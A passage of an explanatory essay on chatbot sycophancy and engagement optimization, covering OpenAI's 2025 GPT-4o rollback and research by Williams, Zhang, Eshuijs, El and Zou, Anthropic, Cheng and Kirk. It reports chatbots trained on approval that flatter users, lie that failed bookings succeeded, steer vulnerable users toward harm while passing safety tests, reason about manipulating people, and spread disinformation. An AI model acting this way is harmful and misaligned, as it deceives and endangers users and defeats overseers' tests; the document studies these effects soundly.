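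Goedecke takes a less charitable view in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*. A dark pattern is a design that tricks people into doing something they would rather not do, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Goedecke thinks sycophancy is largely deliberate, because it helps models win more users and do better on public leaderboards where people vote for the answer they like best. OpenAI certainly wanted people to return. But in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, it instructed them not to be sycophantic, and Altman called the flattery a fault when the update was released. The evidence better fits a company that wanted return visits and tolerated flattery than one that set out to flatter people.

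### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI hedges its explanation, calling it an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI still referred readers of its release notes to the same two posts for an explanation.

The two posts also differ on whether training on ratings was new. In the first, OpenAI says it routinely uses thumbs ratings to teach its models. In the second, it calls them an "additional reward signal" introduced with this update. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, because the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them differently before, for example to select training examples, but it doesn't say so.

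A more important conflict concerns the internal warning. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources say a team recognized over-the-top validation and opened a channel to discuss it. OpenAI may not have counted the channel as formal testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific and correct diagnosis, which is worse than overruling a vague feeling that something was off.

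Neither post gives the reward weights, the number of people in the A/B test, its length or the size of HH's lead. OpenAI doesn't say whether the losing candidates used the new signal. If they all did, the test could compare them with each other and with the existing model, but it couldn't isolate the signal's effect.

These gaps leave room for other explanations. Goedecke cites a post by Mikhail Parakhin, whom he calls an AI insider, about an early memory feature that would have let people read the profile a chatbot had built of them. People took offense at descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid the profiles. Parakhin says this reaction was also the reason for the "extreme sycophancy" training. If he is right about GPT-4o, staff deliberately made the model agreeable because people reacted badly to its criticism. OpenAI does not say this in its posts, and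 outsiders cannot test the claim.

### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced but did not give its name or date. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the late March version that Altman had also called too sycophantic. GG and later versions of GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced them in August.

The rollback therefore undid only the latest step in a trend. eWeek reported at the time that the problem seemed to stem from the update of 27 March, but there were signs of it even earlier. In March, Altman and other executives received a stream of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Some of these people had probably been talking to a version older than GG, which came out only near the end of the month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that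 a series of updates in early 2025 had increased use of ChatGPT and made it behave more like a friend and confidant.

The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases. The count can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or how many would have happened with a less flattering model.

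The evidence for a trend is what Altman, employees and users said. No one has published a measurement of sycophancy for each version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's release process at the time didn't test for it, so the company could easily have missed a gradual change. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not specify exactly how the responses differed. A company that releases a model on that basis may be selecting for a trait it hasn't identified.

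### Did feedback also correct the mistake?

Users objected to the flattering model, and OpenAI rolled back the update within days. Complaints are deployment feedback too, so the rollback seems to count against the idea that user feedback favors flattery.

Different people were reacting in different ways, however.

| Who reacted | How they reacted | What they favored | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
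| ChatGPT users who rated answers | Thumbs up or down on single responses | Sometimes the more agreeable answer | OpenAI trained on the ratings |
| A small number of users in the A/B test | Ratings, choices between two answers, return visits | HH | OpenAI released HH |
| Model Behavior staff | Extended conversations and their own judgment | A less effusive model | OpenAI released HH anyway |
| Vocal users after the release | Public complaints and mocking examples | A less effusive model | OpenAI withdrew HH |

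The A/B test and the public complaints can both have been accurate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If 1 percent of them hated the update, that was 5 million people, more than enough to fill social media with complaints. If the other 99 percent liked it slightly better than the previous version, the update would still win an A/B test.

Goedecke also points out that the software developers who complained on Twitter do not represent most ChatGPT users, and that only OpenAI knows how the wider public responded. He finds it plausible that the average user enjoyed the validation. He thinks the developers objected because the flattery was clumsy, and that they might not have minded a subtler version. If so, complaints would push a company toward flattery that people don't notice.

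Time may explain some of the difference. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user comparing two answers may like being complimented, but may find it irritating by the twentieth time. People in a small test also can't easily tell that strangers are getting the same praise. Once everybody had HH, users could find this out by comparing screenshots.

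Usage data from the days after the release would help settle the matter. OpenAI says it monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback before deciding that the model fell short, but it doesn't say whether people came back less often. If they did, selection by return visits might eventually have removed HH without any public complaints. If return visits stayed high, the correction depended on people objecting loudly and on OpenAI being willing to act against its own usage figures. Embarrassment at public mockery and written rules against sycophancy probably made it easier for the company to act.

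Complaints are also a poor way to identify the users at greatest risk. The people who wrote to Altman in March were delighted with ChatGPT. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great truth to them has no reason to report a fault and may well give the response a thumbs-up.

### Later corrections

OpenAI has since repeatedly adjusted the tone of its models, usually by releasing a new version rather than restoring an old one. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article also cites outside researchers who found that later models were safer than GPT-4o.

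OpenAI's later changes have gone in different directions. On 22 January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. On 10 February, it made the same model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone". On 16 March, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers, such as promises to reveal three more things if the user continued. This habit, which might keep a conversation going, was still present after OpenAI had reduced flattery.

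The release notes also record a rollback in June 2025 that was unrelated to flattery. OpenAI had released a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, intended to improve the length of its responses. It withdrew the version within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which mark potentially problematic material. OpenAI was already measuring content flags, so it discovered the problem without a public outcry.

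OpenAI was still trying to reduce flattery in late 2026. On 29 October it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers with less "excessively flattering language", as Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reported in French. The update applied to Free and Go users and to people who weren't logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their existing main model and got the new version only after using up their quota of GPT-6 messages.

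## What do models learn when they are trained on users' approval or engagement?

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so we can't tell from it what training on ratings does by itself. Researchers can isolate that effect in an experiment that changes only the reward signal. Chai Research and Meta have published such experiments on real users, but they measured how much people liked and used a chatbot, not whether it harmed them. Researchers studying harm have mostly used *simulated users*, language models instructed to play a person and rate the chatbot's replies.

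### Two experiments on real users

People use the app Chai to talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's developers kept users talking for longer without retraining the chatbot itself. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four replies, and a small preference model chose which one to show. The developers trained this preference model mainly on how users behaved in the app, not on ratings they gave. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another counted it as good unless the user pressed the button for an alternative reply.

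The developers then gave groups of new users one of three preference models, or none, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the preference model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise still be active on day 30, a 30.3 percent increase would raise that number to about 13. Irvine and colleagues don't report the actual rates, and each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

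Rewarding longer conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that users would reject seems to have increased retention more. Training on star ratings gave a similar result. A preference model trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent, while one trained to find four-star replies lengthened them by 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Much of the extra retention could therefore come from fewer bad replies rather than anything like attachment. The study measured use and not well-being, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

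Stronger selection, choosing from sixteen replies instead of four, lengthened conversations by about another 14 percent. (The paper is unfinished in places and gives the margin of error for this figure as "X%".) This is culling in Godfrey-Smith's terms, because the chatbot's weights stayed the same and each new message started from the same range of possible replies. Irvine and colleagues also planned to use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the preference model in turn.

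Meta changed the weights in its experiment with heart reactions, which raised hearts by up to 28 percent but reduced helpfulness somewhat. Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Removing these refusals from the predictor's training data helped only slightly. Meta therefore relied on a separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell in both chatbots trained on hearts. The predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

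One of Meta's examples helps explain why the chatbots trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions. A user says the day is going badly, and the original chatbot offers to listen and asks what is on the user's mind. The heart predictor scored another reply higher, one with a promise that tough times would pass and a list of sources of support, but no question at the end. Someone who wanted to talk might have preferred the question. Han and colleagues do not report whether more hearts led people to return more often.

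### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on real people to find out whether it would encourage them to drink. Repeated releases to real users would also have been expensive.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. From every 160 conversations, the researchers took the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up examples and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down examples. They then trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from separate good and bad examples without needing two answers to the same prompt.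 The new version talked with more users, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Williams and colleagues tried four kinds of conversation. In each of them, ratings could reward something that was bad for the user.

| Conversation | Why the ratings were misleading | What training made more common |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful and likes being supported | Encouraging violence, theft or drug use, sometimes with practical advice |
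| Booking a trip or event | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claiming that the booking had worked, or talking the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky step, such as starting to smoke | The user enjoys the step at first and rates later replies more highly | Leaving out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | Agreeing with the user, even on extreme views |

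Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about risky steps. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The experiment shows that earlier safety training did not prevent harmful replies when the ratings rewarded them. The researchers set up the simulated users to like such replies, so the results don't measure how often real people reward them. Williams and colleagues also concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that keeps failing and risky choices that reliably lead to better ratings. The booking case is still informative because anybody would be pleased to hear that a booking had gone through, so the fault in the ratings doesn't depend on a vulnerable or gullible user.

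### Harm aimed at a few users

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a drinking problem presumably don't want encouragement to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and users who preferred sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot keeps in its memory. The vulnerable users' profiles suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

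Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, training produced a model that encouraged harmful behavior in that group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. In one pair of examples, the model gave opposite advice to users whose profiles were almost identical except for their character traits. Other differences between profiles were enough to produce the effect, even when the model wasn't told outright that a user was gullible.

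An invented example shows why the reward favors this. Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and caution a 3, while everyone else gives encouragement a 3 and caution an 8. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the average ratings are

always cautious: 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90

always encouraging: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.12

encouraging only vulnerable users: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

The last policy scores highest, although it beats constant caution by only 0.12 points. As with return rates, the average doesn't show whose conversations changed.

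Standard tests often failed to detect the change too. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original Llama model. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original's. This makes sense because the test questions contain none of the cues that set off the harmful replies. Another language model could detect the most blatant harm in replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, but only the developer has those prompts.

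Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their benefit. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. The reasoning suggests a plan, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer.

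### Safeguards that helped in some cases and backfired in others

Williams and colleagues added safety training to a model trained on user feedback, mixing two public collections of safety examples into every round until these made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. The model still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy conversations almost as much as before. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so it looked safer even though it was still harmful.

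The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried guiding its judgments with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another variant, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant worked best in every setting, and combining variants did not reliably combine their benefits.

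In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Training then favored replies that discouraged the user from booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. These replies received decent ratings, and the filter did not flag them as harmful. The new behavior was arguably worse, because a traveler eventually discovers that a ticket doesn't exist but may never realize that a chatbot talked them out of a trip.

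In therapy talk and political questions, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that had passed the filter. Each of these looked acceptable on its own, but together they pushed the model in the same direction. This weakens the case for relying on a filter, since one that catches every blatant example may still leave enough mild ones to teach the behavior.

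### When the chatbot can't tell who wants flattery

Targeting requires some clue about who will reward what. Without one, the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, and the outcome depends on how many users want validation and how much the others object to it. In the invented example, encouragement gains 6 points with a vulnerable user and loses 5 with anyone else. If a share *s* of users is vulnerable, encouraging everyone raises the average rating when

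6*s* > 5(1 − *s*),

which means that *s* has to exceed about 45 percent. In many conversations, though, people barely mind undeserved support. If the others rated encouragement at 7 instead of 3, they would take off only 1 point, and the condition would be 6*s* > 1 − *s*. Encouraging everyone would then pay once about 14 percent of users were vulnerable. So as more people reward validation, it becomes the better reply in more and more situations, including for users who never wanted it.

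Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested this with simulated users whose goals the model could not see. They used RLVER, a published method for training empathetic chatbots that bases the reward on the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In RLVER's standard set of users, 24.6 percent privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with that share set at 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 percent.

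Then they showed the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two language models checked whether each reply cleared the poster of blame without naming any fault. Two people also labeled a sample of the replies. When the two people agreed, the automatic labels matched theirs at least 96 percent of the time.

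The original model cleared 34 percent of at-fault posters, and training without validation-seekers among the simulated users kept the share at 34 to 36 percent. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The share rose even among posters who had asked for honesty and wanted to know if they were wrong. According to one of the two judges, it rose by 11 points for these posters and 13 points for those who made no request, averaged over the runs with 24.6 or 50 percent validation-seekers.

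The trained models had not become worse at recognizing who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a measure from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* is the share of blameless posters the model clears, and *F* is the share of at-fault posters it clears. *z* converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The original model cleared 61 percent of blameless posters and 34 percent of those at fault, which gives a *d*′ of 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69. A model that cleared 50 percent of those at fault would have the same *d*′ if it also cleared about 75 percent of the blameless. The trained models followed roughly this pattern, clearing more of both groups. They could still distinguish the two groups but took the poster's side on weaker evidence.

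When the model could see each user's stated goal during training, it mostly reproduced the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found. It cleared at least 96 percent of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had not asked for it. So whether feedback produces flattery for a few people or milder flattery for everyone seems to depend partly on what the chatbot knows about its users, and a chatbot with a detailed memory knows more.

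Scores on common sycophancy tests barely changed after either kind of training. The increase in flattery didn't depend on using emotions as the reward. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional score with a general rating of the dialogue from a language model that wasn't given the user's private goal or told to reward agreement. Flattery still increased when half of the simulated users wanted validation, probably because their pleased reactions appeared in the dialogue.

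Zhang and colleagues also examined empathetic models that other groups had released. Five of the six usable models cleared more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their original models did. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the released models differ from the originals in several ways. The researchers had also predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did. In their main experiment, results varied considerably between repeated runs, and one simulator generated all the users.

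A reward's wording can have a similar side effect even without a simulated user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces sycophancy to training that puts too much weight on a single value, such as the user's autonomy. None of the scoring instructions mentions sycophancy, but one lowers the score of responses that challenge the user's position.

### Do larger models resist?

A larger model might be better at finding replies that are both pleasing and responsible, or at working out what each user wants to hear. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found evidence for both. They trained eleven models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, in versions of Williams and colleagues' therapy, risky-advice and political conversations. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the researchers measured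 how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

In therapy talk, larger models did less harm, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and harm. They earned high ratings with warm replies that did not encourage harmful behavior. In the other two settings, larger models did more harm, with correlations of 0.81 for risky advice and 0.72 for politics. Therapy talk casts the model as a counselor and describes the vulnerable user's traits openly, while the other settings use a general-purpose chatbot that has to infer what the user wants from how they write. Controlled changes to the conversations indicated that these differences helped reverse the correlation.

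One model with 4 billion parameters hardly changed during the first half of its training on therapy conversations. Its harmful behavior then rose sharply, and it ended up worse than the two smallest models in the same family. A developer who stopped the trial halfway through would have concluded that the model was safe.

The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst of 160 conversations with different users, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if one person loved it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what the model already writes fairly often. They argue that this makes safety training more likely to hold. This method did not prevent the harm, but it may explain why some models resisted for a while.

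Most of the safety tests examined failed to predict which models would turn harmful. Sycophancy scores did predict harm for risky advice, where models that were less sycophantic before training did much less harm afterwards. Developers could use these scores as an early warning in settings where the model has to infer what people want to hear.

The 2026 study used models that were already old, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Meta's experiment with hearts used a model with 70 billion. None of these experiments tested a leading model of 2026, and extrapolating from small models is risky because therapy and advice showed opposite trends.

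### Competing for customers, voters and readers

People can also reward a message by buying a product, voting for a candidate or sharing a post. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win such choices. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, chose between two versions of a message.

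El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the simulated audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the original model 55.9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Qwen's posts won 57.5 percent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

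El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look larger and more consistent than this. It reports that disinformation in social media rose by 188.6 percent, which is correct for Qwen but amounts to only about three more posts in every hundred. For sales, it pairs a 6.3 percent gain with a 14 percent rise in deception, but these figures come from two separately trained versions of Llama. In the version with the larger sales gain, deception rose by only 5.7 percent. The election figures combine results from two different models, Llama and Qwen.

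The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent on average and populist language in campaigns by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Whether models become more deceptive as they get better at winning therefore depends a good deal on the audience.

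El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales descriptions, which few of these studies have done. These people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the result with simulated customers. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans, but better writing, rather than the false claims, could explain the preference. Real customers, unlike the simulated ones, can also look up a product or return it, and El and Zou suggest that such checks might reduce the harm.

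### From approval to dependence

In these experiments, training on approval led several models that had already had safety training to seek approval in harmful ways. How often this happens in products is less certain, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. Ratings that real people gave to conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude are more direct evidence on that question.

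None of the experiments selects for long-term dependence. Chai came closest in one respect, because its developers compared preference models by how many users were still active after 30 days. But they compared only three models, all trained on immediate reactions. Continued use is also not enough to show dependence, which would involve signs such as being unable to cut down or becoming distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.

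Some researchers have trained models to look further ahead within a conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) reports a method that simulates many ways a conversation could continue and trains the model on replies that lead to greater engagement later. The method was effective in simulated conversations about emotional support and persuading people to support a good cause. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten exchanges, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two exchanges had. Longer sessions may still matter, as they did in Oberman's model.

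Meta's work on its AI characters is closer to repeated selection than any of the laboratory experiments is. But Nie and colleagues did not measure whether people had become dependent, so the results can't show whether selection for engagement also selected for dependence.

To find out whether selecting chatbots for retention makes users dependent, researchers would need to follow several generations of a chatbot. In each generation, developers would pick the version that kept the most users after several months and build the next candidates from it. Researchers would also have to measure dependence separately from use. Deliberately developing a chatbot that makes people dependent would be hard to justify, but companies that have run A/B tests for years could instead survey users who were randomly given different versions. They could then check whether the versions that kept more users also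 left more of them wanting to stop but unable to.

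## Why do people reward these behaviors, and are they better off?

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, examines how people rate real conversations with Claude. It uses a sample of 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and a second set of more than 500,000 conversations, spread over about a year, that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

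### What earns a thumbs-up

The researchers call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe something false about it, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values or does afterwards, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. The potential is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user hands Claude decisions in many areas of life. This potential doesn't always lead to harm. Doctors have similar power over patients, who rely on them to understand their illness, but this disempowers patients only if the doctor acts against what they consider their interests.

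Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on such a short scale. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

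The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use. Across all conversations, 0.048 percent showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and 0.018 percent showed signs that the user had acted in ways their own values didn't support. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

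Most of these users played an active part. Where the potential for distorting reality was moderate or severe, they typically asked for validation, got it and built further claims on it. Claude contributed mostly by agreeing and seldom by making things up.

In the separate collection of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which someone had apparently come to believe something false, presumably without realizing it. But the share was well below average where people had already acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgments against their own values, probably because the signs of such harm often include regret.

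The ratings don't prove that people liked the risky part of the conversation. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, nobody saw an alternative answer, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The researchers suggest that the ratings may show the weakness of training on short-term approval, but may also reflect a "robust human desire to defer".

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would favor disempowering answers, as users did. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers. A preference model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness then picked the best answer from groups of increasing size, much as Chai's preference model picked from four or sixteen replies. The share of disempowering answers among its picks barely changed as the groups grew, although the automated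 grader that identified them was inconsistent. This preference model therefore neither reproduced the tendency in users' ratings nor counteracted it. Training directly on thumbs-ups, as OpenAI did in April 2025, may carry more risk than training on broader judgments of quality.

Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose most sharply around June 2025, and there are several possible explanations for the rise. Risky topics became more popular, but the potential also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out around the same time, but the rise was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people leaving ratings may have changed. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

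### Why flattering advice feels like good advice

Unlike the Claude data, an experiment lets researchers give people different answers to the same kind of question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum where people ask if they were in the wrong. Other forum members had decided the poster was at fault. Participants read a reply that either agreed with this verdict or told them they had done nothing wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds.

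Compared with people who got disapproving replies about their own conflict, those who got approving ones

- rated the replies 9 percent higher in quality
- were 13 percent more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions
- felt 25 percent more strongly that they had been in the right
- were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

On seven-point scales, average scores differed by about one point for people's sense of being right and about half a point for their willingness to make repairs. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants in those disputes wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one.

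People apparently preferred these replies without recognizing them as flattery. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. In one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, approving replies also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Approving replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain how they changed people's minds.

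Friendlier wording did not change participants' judgments of the dispute. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. So a developer could make a chatbot sound less friendly and label it clearly as an AI without making its advice any less one-sided.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval, not with balanced advice. In the live conversations, GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite of all three, so some of the difference in ratings could come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them. Cheng and colleagues also tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. The personal conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so someone who became more certain of being right wasn't necessarily mistaken. The imagined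 disputes are better evidence of bad judgment, because forum members had already found the poster at fault. Participants said they would return, but the researchers didn't measure whether they did.

Flattering advice can also harm someone who never uses the chatbot. If a user decides not to apologize, the other person in the dispute shares the harm, but only the user can rate the advice. Commercial chatbots already give this kind of advice. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

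### Liking, wanting and benefiting

Return visits show at most that people want to use a chatbot. Psychologists distinguish *wanting* something, the drive to seek or continue it, from *liking* it, the pleasure it gives. The two usually rise and fall together, but in some addictions people pursue an activity more while enjoying it less. People can also want and enjoy something that does them no good.

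*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured all three in a four-week trial. The researchers first found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, that made it seek a relationship with the user. Strengthening the pattern made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, talk about itself and show personal interest in the user, while weakening it made the model formal and distant. The researchers made five versions, from very cold to very warm, by adding or subtracting set amounts of the pattern. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

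The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All figures except those for health are points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average effect of warmth | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
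| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end | Compared with answers before the trial |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference at the end | Compared with scores before the trial |

Liking and wanting thus diverged. Over the weeks, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging, yet the warm versions left them sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship.

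Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, and may partly have been a reaction to the approaching end, because people were about to lose daily access. The researchers also set the schedule of conversations, so the trial can't show who would have returned by choice. As a behavioral test, they offered people extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent took it. But on average, people didn't say goodbye to warm versions significantly more often than to cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

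Liking and wanting the chatbot rose together for 45.2 percent of participants and fell together for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The difference is only about four percentage points, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The estimate rises to one in eleven when the comparison combines warmth with emotional topics.

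The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Personal topics increased people's reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warmth. They also left people with slightly worse emotional health than political topics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't mean that discussing personal matters was harmful, because a separate group who had only one conversation with the chatbot ended the month with about the same emotional health as people who had discussed personal matters throughout. People who had discussed politics were doing slightly better. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

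Warm versions briefly improved people's mood, but the effect faded over the month, with no lasting benefit and no harm on average. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect of warmth is probably small, at least over four weeks and in the general population.

Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot that could read their earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, and it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, but it barely changed how much they liked the chatbot. This weakens the idea that memory by itself attaches people to a chatbot, though a month of short conversations may be too little for notes about someone's life to become valuable.

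People found the moderately warm version most appealing and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put them off. A developer who selected for engagement would therefore tend to settle near the level of warmth that also produced the most attachment. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28 on a scale where the moderately warm version is at 0.5 and the warmest is at 1.

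The timing of a test also affects its result. A developer who asked people to rate one conversation would see an 11-point advantage for warm versions, but one who waited four weeks would see a 4-point advantage. A longer test of return visits might not help in the same way, because it measures something closer to wanting, which grew over time.

### What heavy use can and can't show

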